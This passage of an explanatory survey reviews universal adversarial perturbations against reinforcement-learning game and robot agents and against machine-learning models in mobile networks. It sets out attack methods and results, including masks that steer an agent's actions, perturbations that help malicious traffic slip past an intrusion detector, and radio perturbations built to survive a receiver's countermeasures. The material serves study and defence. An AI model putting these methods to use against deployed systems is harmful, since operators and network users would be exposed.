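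UAP-S (S for "state", the whole stack) has a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack, while UAP-O (O for "observation", a single frame) uses the same pattern in all four. The attacker computes the UAP-O pattern by averaging DeepFool's direction over the frames. For example, if that direction has the values 4, 0, −2 and 2 for one pixel across the four frames, UAP-O uses their average, 1, for that pixel in every frame.

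Because of this averaging, UAP-O adds the same pattern to every frame. This leaves the differences between frames unchanged, and those differences carry the information about movement. UAP-S can alter them, which may be part of the reason it is the stronger attack. But UAP-S has to match each pattern to the right position in the stack. That is easy if every stack consists of four new frames, because the attacker can cycle through the patterns. If the stack instead moves forward one frame at a time, each frame passes through all four positions, and only UAP-O's pattern suits all of them.

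The third attack, OSFW(U), does without DeepFool and without the selection of important inputs. It averages the gradient over the first k inputs of the recording and takes one step of size ε along the sign of the average:

v = ε · sign( (1/k) Σ ∇ₛ[−log Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)] )

Here sᵢ is a recorded stack, aᵢ is the action the agent chose for it, and Q is the copied network's Q-value. An earlier attack called OSFW does this calculation at the start of every game and applies the result to the rest of that game. Tekgul and colleagues made it universal (the U in the name) by doing the calculation once, on a recording, and reusing the result in later games.

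Perturbations with the same ε can differ in overall size. OSFW(U) changes nearly every input value by the full 0.01, so its v has a length of about 0.01 × √28,224 = 1.68. UAP-S and UAP-O produce smaller perturbations because they use DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's action.

### Results on Pong, Breakout and Freeway

Random noise within the same budget caused no significant loss. FGSM did the most damage overall, and UAP-S came second in almost every case. At ε = 0.004, about one grey level out of 255, UAP-S cut the return of all nine agents by more than half. UAP-O became effective at about 0.006. Tekgul and colleagues report that at 0.01, every attack completely destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway.

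The following table gives average returns over ten games for the DQN agents at ε = 0.01, along with the computing times for Pong:

| Attack | Pong return | Freeway return | Computation before the game | Computation during the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 0.0 | none | 1.3 ms per input |
| OSFW | −20.0 | 2.0 | none | 5.3 s |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms |
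| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |

In Pong, an agent that had won every point lost all or nearly all points to the computer when attacked. "Completely destroyed" slightly overstates the result for Freeway, where the DQN agent kept about 12% of its return under UAP-O.

OSFW(U) did at least as well as UAP-S and UAP-O in both games, although it takes only one step and uses every kind of input. Selecting the important moments was therefore not necessary for these two agents at this budget. It might matter more at smaller budgets, where the attacks have not yet driven the return to its minimum.

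The exception on Freeway is hard to interpret. The 2017 FGSM study found that agents trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, seemed more resistant than DQN agents, so the algorithm might offer some protection. But the PPO agents on Pong and Breakout collapsed like the others. The resistance could also come from one unusual training run, since there was only one agent for each combination of game and algorithm. Playing ten games with each agent shows how much its results vary from one play to the next, but doesn't measure variation between training runs.

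Atari games may also be unusually easy targets, because successive frames look alike and one game resembles another. To check this, Tekgul and colleagues ran OSFW(U) on the image classifier VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10. It fooled the network on at most 30% of images, compared with 78% for the 2016 algorithm. They conclude that UAP-S would also be more effective than OSFW(U) in more varied environments. This is plausible, but OSFW(U) probably did poorly because it takes only one step, not because it averages gradients. The method Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 also averages gradients, but it takes 1,000 steps and fools the same network on 94% of images.

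These results are for agents without a defence. The same paper tests two defences and a new detector. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that newer defences built on diffusion models can reduce the effect of size-limited perturbations even when ε is large.

### Time and memory

The games run at 60 frames per second, so a new frame arrives every 16.7 ms. The Pong DQN agent takes a fraction of a millisecond to respond, which leaves the attacker about 16.3 ms. Adding a stored perturbation takes 0.027 ms.

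OSFW takes 5.3 seconds to compute its perturbation. The agent makes about 80 more decisions in that time, so the attacker must either freeze the game or let it run unattacked. FGSM, however, takes only 1.3 ms, well within the time between decisions, so speed alone does not make a universal perturbation necessary.

FGSM computes its perturbation from the whole stack of four frames, so it can't begin until the last one has arrived. By then, the agent has already stored the first three, and the attacker would have to change them in its memory. Tekgul and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic, since an attacker with that much access could simply overwrite the memory and wouldn't need a subtle perturbation. A precomputed v avoids the problem because the attacker can add it to each frame before the agent stores that frame.

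This advantage should outlast the advantage in speed, because faster hardware shortens the calculation but doesn't let the attacker change a frame the agent has already stored. An attacker could still apply FGSM to the newest frame alone, as an earlier study of Atari agents did (discussed below), but that attack is weaker.

### Walker2d and Humanoid

Tekgul and colleagues also attacked two PPO agents that control bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One controls Walker2d, a pair of legs that walks in two dimensions, and the other controls Humanoid, a full body with many joints. The agents receive measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than pictures. Each action is a list of numbers that sets how hard to drive each joint, which is called continuous control.

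This breaks the method used for the games. With a few buttons to choose from, the attacker can look for a v that makes a different button the preferred one. With continuous actions, there is no list of Q-values to reorder. The researchers therefore attacked the critic. They looked for a small v that lowers the critic's estimate of the situation by at least a set amount α:

V(s + v) + α < V(s)

They hoped that an input the critic rates as bad would also lead the actor to a bad action. But only the actor chooses the action, and the agent can run without the critic after training.

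An attack that lowers the critic's estimate can have little effect on the actor's output. Suppose a hypothetical robot measures the height h of its body and the angle a of its ankle. The critic's estimate is 10h + a, and the actor drives the ankle with a force of −2a. The smallest change in the measurements that lowers the estimate by 1 is about −0.099 in h and −0.0099 in a. It changes the force by only 0.02, because it is almost entirely in h, which the actor does not use. A change of the same length applied entirely to a would change the force by 0.2.

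The attacks in MuJoCo lowered the average return over 50 episodes, but they needed an ε of about 0.2 to be effective, which is 20 times the budget of 0.01 for the games. The two budgets can't be compared directly as measures of robustness, because one limits changes to joint measurements and the other limits changes to pixel brightness. The weak link between critic and actor is a likely reason for the larger budget, and this is a limitation of the attack rather than a strength of the agent. Tekgul and colleagues suggest copying the actor as well and choosing v to change its actions as much as possible, but they did not test this.

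FGSM was the most effective attack on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the universal perturbation did more damage than FGSM once ε reached 0.12. (UAP-S and UAP-O are identical here, because the agent receives one set of measurements at a time instead of a stack.)

The practical case for a universal perturbation is weaker for these agents. The attacker has about 7.9 ms per input, and FGSM needs only 0.3 to 0.35 ms. The objection that FGSM requires access to the agent's memory, which Tekgul and colleagues repeat, doesn't apply to an agent that uses only the current measurements, because there are no older ones for the attacker to rewrite. OSFW takes about 20 ms instead of several seconds, which is much closer to real time. A universal perturbation still has the advantages that a stored v takes less than 0.03 ms to add and doesn't require the attacker to read the measurements, though computing it beforehand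 takes 9 to 36 seconds.

### One mask for each action

The attacks described so far try to make the agent perform badly, without choosing which actions it takes. *CopyCAT*, an earlier attack by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), tries to control the agent's behaviour. The attacker computes a separate pattern, or mask, for each action in the game. Each mask is a targeted universal perturbation, meant to make the agent choose that action whatever is on the screen.

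To compute the mask δₐ for action a, the attacker records 10,000 frames from the agent's games and looks for the δₐ that makes the average of

log π(a | o + δₐ, earlier frames)

as large as possible. Here π is the probability that the agent chooses a, and o is the newest frame in its stack. The largest change to any pixel has to stay below ε, and a second term can keep the mask's overall length down.

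During a game, the attacker runs a second policy of its choosing. At each step, this policy picks an action, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. The attacker leaves the older frames as the agent stored them, so it needs no access to the agent's memory. Unlike with a single fixed v, the attacker has to observe the game, because the second policy picks actions based on what is happening. The attacker still computes no gradients during play.

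An attacker with several masks can also swap a controller's decisions, which a single v can't do to a linear controller. If one mask forces braking and another prevents it, an attacker who can see the road can cause either decision whenever it would do the most harm.

To test whether they had taken over an agent's behaviour, Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents and tried to make them play like Rainbow, a later algorithm that scores higher. If a DQN agent's score rose to Rainbow's level, that would be evidence that it was playing as Rainbow would. They chose Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid because the two algorithms' scores are far apart in these games, and attacked five separately trained DQN agents in 80 games each.

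With ε of at least 0.04 and little pressure to keep the masks small, the agents chose the attacker's intended action more than 99% of the time and their scores reached Rainbow's. The comparison attack was the version of FGSM that changes only the newest frame. It produced the intended action at most about 75% of the time on Space Invaders and did not bring the score up to Rainbow's in any of the three games. In this case, the stored masks beat a perturbation computed for each frame. FGSM takes only one gradient step, whereas the attacker can refine the masks in advance for as long as necessary.

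The results also show that a high success rate can be misleading in a control task. One setting of CopyCAT produced the intended action 85% of the time, but the score stayed below Rainbow's. If failures were independent, an agent that follows 85% of its instructions would get through ten steps without an error only about 20% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that follows 99% of them.

A score measures behaviour only indirectly, because two players can reach the same total in different ways. DQN and Rainbow also learn the same task, so they agree on some actions without any attack. To account for this agreement, Hussenot and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained DQN network with random weights. CopyCAT could make this network follow Rainbow too, and FGSM could do so at least as well, which suggests that training makes a network harder to steer.

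### How much depends on an exact copy

CopyCAT includes a preliminary black-box test on Air Raid. The attacker had four other DQN agents trained with the same algorithm as the target. For each action, the attacker computed 100 candidate masks designed to work on any weighted mixture of the four agents, tried them on the target, and kept the best. The attack worked, though less well than when the masks were computed from the target's own weights.

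Tekgul and colleagues did not test whether their perturbations transfer between networks. Their attacker copies the target's weights exactly, so the perturbation was computed on the same network it was used to attack. Their results therefore show what a universal perturbation can do when the attacker has the weights. The researchers name a black-box version as future work.

Two of the same researchers later tested how close the copy has to be. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses universal perturbations to identify stolen agents. If a suspect agent makes the same mistakes as the original when both receive the same perturbation, it is probably a copy. A thief may train the stolen agent a little further to hide its origin, so Tekgul and Asokan trained some agents for another 200 episodes at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. They then looked at inputs where the original and the altered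 copy had chosen the same action before the perturbation, and where the perturbation fooled the original.

For perturbations computed with DeepFool, the altered copy made the same wrong choice as the original in 78% of cases for the A2C agent on Pong, 40% for PPO and only 12% for DQN. For perturbations that followed the average gradient and used the whole budget of 0.05, the figures were between 92% and 98%. (A different choice does not prove that the copy resisted, since it may have made another mistake.)

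Tekgul and Asokan attribute the gap to how far each method moves past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops just after crossing the nearest boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can undo its effect, while a step that uses the whole budget lands well beyond the boundary. An attacker's smaller, less visible perturbation may therefore stop working after a routine update to the agent.

Tekgul and Asokan could not find a working perturbation with the DeepFool method for a DQN agent playing Ms. Pac-Man within a budget of 0.05, five times what was enough on Pong. They did find perturbations for the same agent with the gradient-based method.

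### An agent with a memory of its own

Universal attacks on reinforcement learning have since spread to other kinds of system. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) attack agents that detect intrusions into computer networks. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* steers robots that learned by imitation instead of from rewards. It uses stored patterns that the attacker can switch on and off, similar to CopyCAT's masks.

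The most informative recent test on game-playing and walking agents is Wang and colleagues' test of DreamerV3. The older agents receive only the last few frames, while DreamerV3 chooses its actions from an internal summary of everything it has seen, which it updates with each new frame. The perturbation budget of 24/255, about 0.094, is more than nine times the 0.01 that was enough for the older agents.

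On Pong, a single fixed pattern lowered DreamerV3's score only from 21 to 18, still a comfortable win. On Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements such as finding resources, it lowered the score from 10.1 to 7.1, and on the simulated walking task from 952 to 731. The attack began only at step 200 of up to 1,000, so the agent had already collected some of its reward. If reward accrues evenly on the walking task, the pattern removed about 29% of the reward still available, compared with 23% of the total. Even allowing for the late start, DreamerV3 did far better on Pong than the older DQN agent, which lost every point.

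Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of frame-by-frame attacks to the internal summary, which smooths out brief disturbances. This explains less about a fixed pattern, which stays the same in every frame. Their universal attack also differs from the 2021 version. It follows the average gradient of a loss that measures how much the agent's action probabilities change, and it neither uses DeepFool nor selects important moments. Since the agent, the attack and the starting point all differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. It does show that the collapse of the older Atari agents doesn't reliably predict how a fixed pattern will affect a newer agent.

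Their own attack, CIVA, combines fixed patterns, as in a universal perturbation, with a mixture chosen for each frame, as in an input-specific one. Before the game, the attacker computes perturbations for 600 separate frames, each chosen to lower the critic's estimate of future reward. The singular values of this collection, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used to analyse perturbations on ImageNet, show that 32 directions, out of 12,288 for a 64 by 64 colour frame, account for over 95% of the perturbations' total squared size. The attacker stores these directions as 32 patterns. During the game, the attacker takes eight gradient steps per frame to choose how to mix the patterns, then blends each mixture with the previous one so that the perturbation changes slowly.

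| Task | No attack | Fixed pattern | Mixture of 32 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 952 | 731 | 704 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Adjusting the mixture to each frame made a large difference only on Pong. The two attacks tied on Crafter, and the 27-point gap on the walking task is weak evidence of a difference because each attack was run for only five episodes. The choice of directions mattered more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 32 stored directions with random ones on the walking task, the loss of reward fell from 26% to 7%. This extends the geometric explanation from image classifiers to a controller, since the directions that do harm on one frame largely do harm on others.

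CIVA also attacks the critic, the strategy that needed such a large budget in MuJoCo. It may work better here because DreamerV3's actor and critic both take the same internal summary as input, so a perturbation that distorts the summary affects both.

Wang and colleagues describe a fall in the Pong score from 21 to 3 as a drop of 86%, but the score can go as low as −21, so the agent lost 18 of a possible 42 points and still finished ahead of its opponent. By the same formula, the DQN agent's fall from 21 to −21 would be a drop of 200%. The Pong scores under all six attacks in the comparison are also whole numbers. Averages over five games would rarely all be whole numbers, so the published figures may be rounded or come from fewer games.

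## Radio power allocation, radio signals and intrusion detection

An attacker on a video game can change each pixel separately, and any pattern within the budget is a valid input. Other controllers receive inputs that must obey rules from outside the model, which researchers call domain constraints. For example, a radio wave reaches the receiver at a phase the attacker can't predict. A network connection record is inconsistent if the packet count doubles while the duration and the packets per second stay the same. A universal perturbation that ignores such constraints may fail in practice.

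### Power allocation in a base station

A mobile base station divides a limited amount of transmission power among the phones in its cell. Giving one phone more power strengthens its signal but increases interference for the others. An optimisation program can calculate a good division, and researchers have trained neural networks to predict its output from the phones' positions alone.

Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, attacked neural networks that allocate power. They used input-specific perturbations, which required knowing the position of every phone. To get accurate positions, an attacker might have to impersonate parts of the mobile network and ask the phones for location reports. Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, considered this too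 complex to be realistic and computed universal perturbations instead.

The simulated network has four cells, each 250 metres square with a 100-antenna base station and five phones. The neural network takes 40 numbers as input, two coordinates for each of the 20 phones. For a given cell, it outputs five powers and their sum, which must not exceed 500 milliwatts.

This is a regression task, so the model outputs numbers instead of a label, and a successful attack has to be defined by a threshold. Millán Santos and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the five powers added up to more than 500 milliwatts. Such an allocation is infeasible because the base station can't transmit that much power.

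The test is clear but misses some kinds of harm. Suppose each of five phones should get 100 milliwatts. A perturbation that raises every power to 101 counts as a success, although the base station could correct this by multiplying each power by 500/505. A perturbation that moves 90 milliwatts from one phone to another leaves the first with almost no signal, but it doesn't count as a success because the total is still 500. The paper mentions rescaling as a possible countermeasure but does not test it. It measures harm only at the model's output, not in the quality of the phones' connections.

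The researchers built the perturbation in two ways, both using the gradient of the total power with respect to the positions. The first is the 2016 algorithm for images, but it replaces DeepFool's step with the smallest step along the sign of the gradient that raises the total power above 500 milliwatts.

The second method computes the gradients for 1,500 samples and makes them the rows of a matrix. It then finds the first principal direction u, the one that accounts for the largest share of the gradients' squared length, and sets

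v = ε · sign(u)

This method applies the idea of shared directions from the image experiments to a list of coordinates. It was both stronger and faster, taking about 6 minutes per cell compared with 48 for the other method.

With white-box access, universal perturbations made up to 60% of allocations infeasible. With black-box access, they made up to 40% infeasible, using a surrogate with more parameters than the target. Random perturbations made far fewer allocations infeasible. Input-specific attacks made more infeasible, as in the earlier study, where they reached 86%. The universal figures come from the best of about 50 runs, so a single run would typically do worse. The budgets have no unit, so it is hard to tell how far the attack moves a phone on the map. Neither method checks that a phone stays inside its cell.

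Of the two ways the base station could combine its antennas, the more efficient one was also easier to attack. It takes interference into account and allows a better power allocation, but the predicted totals then lie much closer to the 500-milliwatt limit, so a smaller perturbation is enough to exceed it.

Later work on this task has focused on defences. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) retrains the same networks on perturbed inputs, and *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) uses a second network to clean the inputs. Both test input-specific attacks and still measure success by the infeasible total.

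### Signals perturbed over the air

The power-allocation attack assumes that the attacker can alter the numbers the model receives. In Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, the attacker has only a transmitter. They studied three uses of neural networks in radio:

- a link in which one network encodes each message and another decodes it
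- a classifier that recognises which of 11 modulation schemes a signal uses, that is, how the signal carries its data
- a receiver for OFDM, the method by which 4G and Wi-Fi spread data over many frequencies

The attacker broadcasts a weak signal at the same time as the legitimate transmitter. The receiver's antenna picks up the sum x + n + v, where x is the legitimate signal, n is natural noise and v is the perturbation. An input-specific perturbation depends on x, but by the time the attacker has received x and computed the perturbation, x has already reached the receiver. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker can prepare it without knowing x.

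Phase is harder to deal with. Each sample of a radio signal has two components, which engineers treat as the coordinates of a point. On the way to the receiver, the attacker's signal rotates by an angle θ relative to the transmitter's. A point (a, b) becomes

(a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ)

A rotation of 180° turns v into −v, which may push the signal away from the decision boundary instead of across it. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is about 12.5 centimetres, so moving the attacker's antenna about 6 centimetres closer to the receiver flips the sign. To control the rotation angle θ, the attacker would have to coordinate closely with the devices under attack. Bahramali and colleagues instead rotate the perturbation by a random angle during training, so that it has to work at any angle.

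Timing is also uncertain, because the attacker's clock and distance from the receiver differ from the transmitter's. A perturbation that arrives a few samples late disturbs the wrong part of the signal. The study's model includes the random phase but not this delay. In the OFDM test, for instance, the attacker adds one perturbation to each frame, which assumes the two line up.

A further weakness of a single fixed perturbation v is that the receiver can estimate it from pilots, signals known in advance that transmitters regularly send so that the receiver can measure the channel. Subtracting the known pilot from the received signal leaves only noise and v. Averaging the remainder over 10,000 pilots shrinks the noise by a factor of √10,000 = 100 but leaves v unchanged. The receiver can then subtract v from every later signal.

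For this reason, Bahramali and colleagues trained a generator network, as others had done for images, so that the attacker can send a different universal perturbation each time. At first, the patterns were so similar that subtracting their average still cancelled much of the attack, so the researchers added a term that rewards differences between successive patterns. Another optional term makes the patterns resemble natural noise. With a moderate weight on this term, the score of a network trained to tell the patterns from noise fell from a near-perfect 0.99 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing, and the attack was only slightly weaker.

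Without a defence, the generator had little advantage over a fixed pattern in attacks on modulation recognition or OFDM. Its advantage appeared when the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation. The modulation classifier was right 69% of the time without an attack. With subtraction, a fixed pattern lowered this only to 67%, but the generator lowered it to 23%. Retraining the decoder on perturbed messages also stopped the fixed pattern, while the generator still raised the share of wrongly decoded messages by four orders of magnitude. In that test, the perturbation had about a quarter of the signal's power.

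The decoder and the OFDM receiver output the message itself, so their error rates directly measure the harm to the link, although the link was simulated. For the modulation classifier, the study measures only wrong labels, not what a system would do with them.

More recent work uses recordings from real hardware. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on classifiers that identify a device by the small manufacturing flaws that distort its signal. The researchers recorded 20 transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard, in two groups of ten. Without using the target classifiers or their devices, they computed universal perturbations from the first group, then applied them to classifiers trained on the second. One classifier misidentified 81.7% of packets.

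The success rate levels off at 90%, however strong the perturbation. At that point the classifier assigns every packet to the same device, which is the correct label for one packet in ten. The linear calculation for image classifiers predicts this ceiling for ten equally common labels.

A perturbation computed from recordings made in late summer 2022 was still about as effective on signals from the following December and January. But Ma and colleagues added it on a computer to the processed picture of the signal that the classifier receives, and did not transmit it. A real attacker would still have to find a radio wave that produces the right pattern after the receiver processes it. The harm shown is again a wrong label, and no device gained access to a network.

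### Intrusion detection and the arithmetic of a connection

An intrusion detector watches network traffic and decides whether each connection is harmless or part of an attack. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN agent to make this decision. Its input is a record of 76 numbers that describe one connection, such as how long it lasted and how many packets went each way. The records come from CICIDS2018, a public collection of harmless and malicious traffic.

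The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, but its task has hardly any control loop. Its action is the label it gives to a record, and the next record is drawn at random from the training data, so its decisions do not affect which record comes next. The discount γ is 0.001, so the next reward counts for a thousandth of the current one. In practice, the agent is a two-class classifier, and the experiment provides little evidence about errors that build up over time.

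The attack is more informative about domain constraints. Zhang and colleagues divide the features into three groups:

1. The attacker may change five features: the number of packets in each direction, the number of bytes in each direction, and the duration. Each has to stay within the range found in the data.
2. Eight features follow from these five by a formula, so the attack recalculates them. Packets per second, for example, is the number of packets divided by the duration.
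3. The other 63 features stay as they are.

The five changes correspond to things an attacker can do to real traffic, such as splitting packets, padding them, delaying them or sending more of them.

Suppose a connection sends 10 packets in 2 seconds, or 5 per second. If the attacker adds 10 packets, the recalculated rate is 10 per second. For a connection that sends 10 packets in a tenth of a second, the same addition raises the rate from 100 to 200 per second. The perturbation is therefore the same for every connection in the five features that the attacker controls, but its effect on the recalculated features depends on the connection.

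The researchers again adapted the 2016 algorithm to compute v, replacing DeepFool with an FGSM step towards the label "harmless" that changes only the permitted features. A stronger version is based on the idea that a universal perturbation acts as a dominant feature. It chooses v to maximize the correlation between the network's internal response to v alone and its response to the perturbed record.

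Without an attack, the detector was right about 99.78% of the test records. The table gives the share of malicious connections that it missed at ε = 0.04, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Malicious connections missed |
|---|---|
| FGSM and its iterative version, BIM (input-specific) | about 40% |
| Universal, standard loss | about 40% |
| Universal, moves the internal response away from the original | about 45% |
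| Universal, makes neurons respond as strongly as possible | about 75% |
| Universal, correlation loss | about 90% |

At the same budget, the correlation attack lowered overall accuracy to about 65%, an error rate of about 35%. Malicious connections make up 38% of the test set, so missing 90% of them accounts for 34 of those 35 percentage points. Nearly all the errors are therefore missed attacks.

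An attacker who may choose a separate change for each record could choose v for all of them, so the best input-specific attack is at least as effective as the best universal one. The gap between 90% and 40% therefore means that FGSM and BIM failed to find changes that exist, not that universal perturbations are inherently stronger. The constraints also reduced BIM's effectiveness by more than half.

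A budget of 0.04 may also be larger than it sounds. If the longest connection in the data lasts 100 seconds, the attacker can add up to 4 seconds to any connection, including one that normally lasts a tenth of a second.

Largely the same team has since published a stronger attack. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* describes an attack that seeks a perturbation large enough in effect to push records well past the decision boundary, so that nearby records cross it too. The attack then concentrates the perturbation budget on the most influential features, and it worked best with just three. On two other traffic datasets, the detector missed about 43% and 78% of malicious connections.

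The newer method can still produce inconsistent records, because it shrinks the whole perturbation to fit the budget after recalculating the dependent features. Suppose a connection sends 1,000 bytes in 10 packets, an average of 100 bytes each. Doubling the number of packets lowers the average to 50. Halving both changes to fit the budget then gives 15 packets averaging 75 bytes, or 1,125 bytes in total, but the record still lists 1,000.

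Both studies edit stored records and measure the harm to the model's output. Neither sends altered traffic through a running detector or checks whether the malicious connection would still work as an attack.

### Forecasts from overlapping windows

Unlike separate connection records, successive inputs to a traffic forecaster share measurements. Mobile operators forecast demand to reserve enough capacity for each cell. A typical forecaster uses a window of recent measurements that moves forward one step at a time. With a window of six, the noon measurement appears in six successive inputs, moving from the last position to the first.

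This rules out most universal perturbations. A pattern (v₁, …, v₆) added to every window would have to change the noon measurement by v₆ in the first forecast and by v₅ in the next, so all six entries must be equal. For the same reason, only UAP-O suits an Atari agent whose stack moves forward one frame at a time.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, turn this into a formal rule that each moment gets one change, shared by all the windows that contain it. They choose the change by adding up the gradients from all those windows. With changes of at most 10% of each value, the attack raised the squared error of four models that forecast electricity-transformer data by 10.9% on average. The best of the older methods raised it by 6.4% after Su and colleagues adapted it to the rule. Because each moment has its own change, this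 is not a universal perturbation. The calculation also uses the whole recorded series, including values that a live attacker would not have yet.

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, study a more constrained attacker, who can't change past measurements and doesn't know future ones. At each step, the attacker estimates the coming traffic and queries the forecaster with the newest measurement raised, lowered and unchanged. The attacker then uses whichever version should produce the worst forecast. Devices under the attacker's control raise the measurement by sending extra data and lower it by disconnecting.

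The researchers gave each forecast a penalty, which was high if the forecast reserved too little capacity and otherwise grew with the excess. On traffic recorded in Milan, changes of 10% of peak traffic raised the average penalty from 0.13 to 0.31 and the share of forecasts that fell short of demand from 2.9% to 10.5%. On a second dataset, from 5G base stations, the average penalty rose less, from 0.13 to 0.23, and the share that fell short rose from 2.3% to 4.4%.

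The attack shifted the forecasts by similar amounts in both cases, but more of the Milan forecasts had been just above demand, so a small shift took them below it. The base station whose powers came close to the 500-milliwatt limit was vulnerable for the same reason.

These figures come from recorded traffic and a cost formula, not from a running network. Miermont and colleagues also simulated the attacker's estimates by adding noise to the true future values. When the attack stops, its effect is largest on the next forecast and fades as the altered measurements leave the window. A constant offset is the one fixed pattern that overlapping windows allow. Its effect would not fade during the attack, but the attacker would have to keep up the extra traffic throughout.

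## Two decision programs in an open mobile network

Most of the radio studies described so far measure harm only at the model's output. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, also examined the effects on the network. They attacked two programs that control base stations, using perturbations that could be made without knowing the models' weights or architecture. One program detects jamming, and the other switches cells off to save power.

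### Open RAN and its two controllers

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. Operators have traditionally bought each base station as a closed package from one manufacturer. Open RAN divides the base station into parts with published interfaces, so operators can combine parts from several suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes the specifications.

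The design also adds two controllers, both of which can run programs from outside developers:

- The near-real-time controller runs xApps. An xApp measures, decides and acts in a cycle of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second.
- The non-real-time controller runs rApps. Their cycles take longer than a second, and often minutes or hours.

*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) compares the arrangement to a phone app store, where the operator owns the platform and outside developers supply software that runs on it.

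The programs on a controller read shared measurements of the network, such as how busy each cell is or how many transmissions fail. Gajjar and colleagues assume the attacker can read the target program's inputs and decisions, and alter the inputs before the target reads them. In slides on the study, they add that the attacker can't see the target's architecture, gradients or training data, and can't submit test inputs to it.

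The assumption that an attacker can alter inputs is strong. An attacker who can rewrite measurements could make a busy cell look empty by entering false values, without using machine learning. A small perturbation is worth the extra effort only if a person or another program checks the measurements for implausible values. The study's contribution therefore depends on how small its perturbations are.

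### How far operators use these programs

Slower programs are closer to everyday use than fast ones. In July 2025, AT&T put an outside developer's rApp on its live network, the first case of its kind according to Converge Digest's *AT&T first to deploy third-party rApp on live network via Ericsson platform*. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) surveyed 50 large operators, who expected their automation through rApps to more than triple within two years. An engineer at one North American operator said that its rApps already work around the clock. When a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap without human approval.

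The survey can't show how common rApps are among operators in general. Ericsson, which sells a platform for rApps, commissioned the survey, and the researchers interviewed only people whose companies already had automation projects.

Other accounts from 2026 are mixed. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026) says large deployments are under way but slower than many had expected. Kizhakedath, in *Open RAN in 2026*, calls the technology a long-term aspiration for most operators until suppliers solve problems such as security and cost. RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum* (2026) nevertheless reports a market forecast that spending on the controllers and their programs will grow by 40% a year until 2030.

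xApps are less evident than rApps outside the laboratory. According to a forecast in RCR Wireless News (2024), operators would use rApps for optimisation, but xApps were unlikely to appear soon. The attack on the power-saving rApp therefore concerns a type of program that operators have begun to use, while the attack on the jamming detector, an xApp, is more of a warning about a type they may use later.

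### Earlier attacks that used the model's weights

The NextG Wireless Lab, which took part in the 2025 study, had already attacked jamming detectors twice. Both times, the attacker had white-box access and computed a new perturbation for each input.

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, tested attacks on a detector in a simulated 5G network. The detector distinguished a clean signal from two kinds of interference with 99.9% accuracy. PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small FGSM steps and keeps the perturbation within the budget after each one, lowered the accuracy to zero at ε = 0.04. A single FGSM step lowered it only to about a third, the accuracy of guessing among three labels. The simulated network's average capacity fell as the base station responded to the wrong kind of interference.

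Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, replaced the simulation with real radio signals in a laboratory. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for a detector that uses pictures of the signal, and from 97.9% to 3.7% for a version that uses numerical measurements. Data rates also dropped.

Gajjar and colleagues kept the jamming detector and the laboratory network but assumed the attacker had no access to the weights. They also added universal perturbations, arguing that an xApp's short cycle leaves too little time to compute a new perturbation for each input.

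### The jamming detector

The detector's input is a spectrogram, a picture that shows how strong a signal is at each frequency over a short time. Each picture has 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, which makes 49,152 numbers. A small neural network with four convolutional layers classifies each picture as interference or no interference.

The detector's output determines how the base station has the phone encode its data. On a clear channel, the phone can send many bits at once with little redundancy, but under jamming, a slower and more redundant encoding gets more data through. For example, if a fast encoding carries 10 megabits per second and jamming destroys 60% of the data blocks, 4 megabits per second get through. A slower encoding that carries 6 megabits per second and loses 5% of its blocks delivers 5.7. The base station adapts the encoding to the conditions when the detector reports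 interference, and otherwise uses a fixed encoding.

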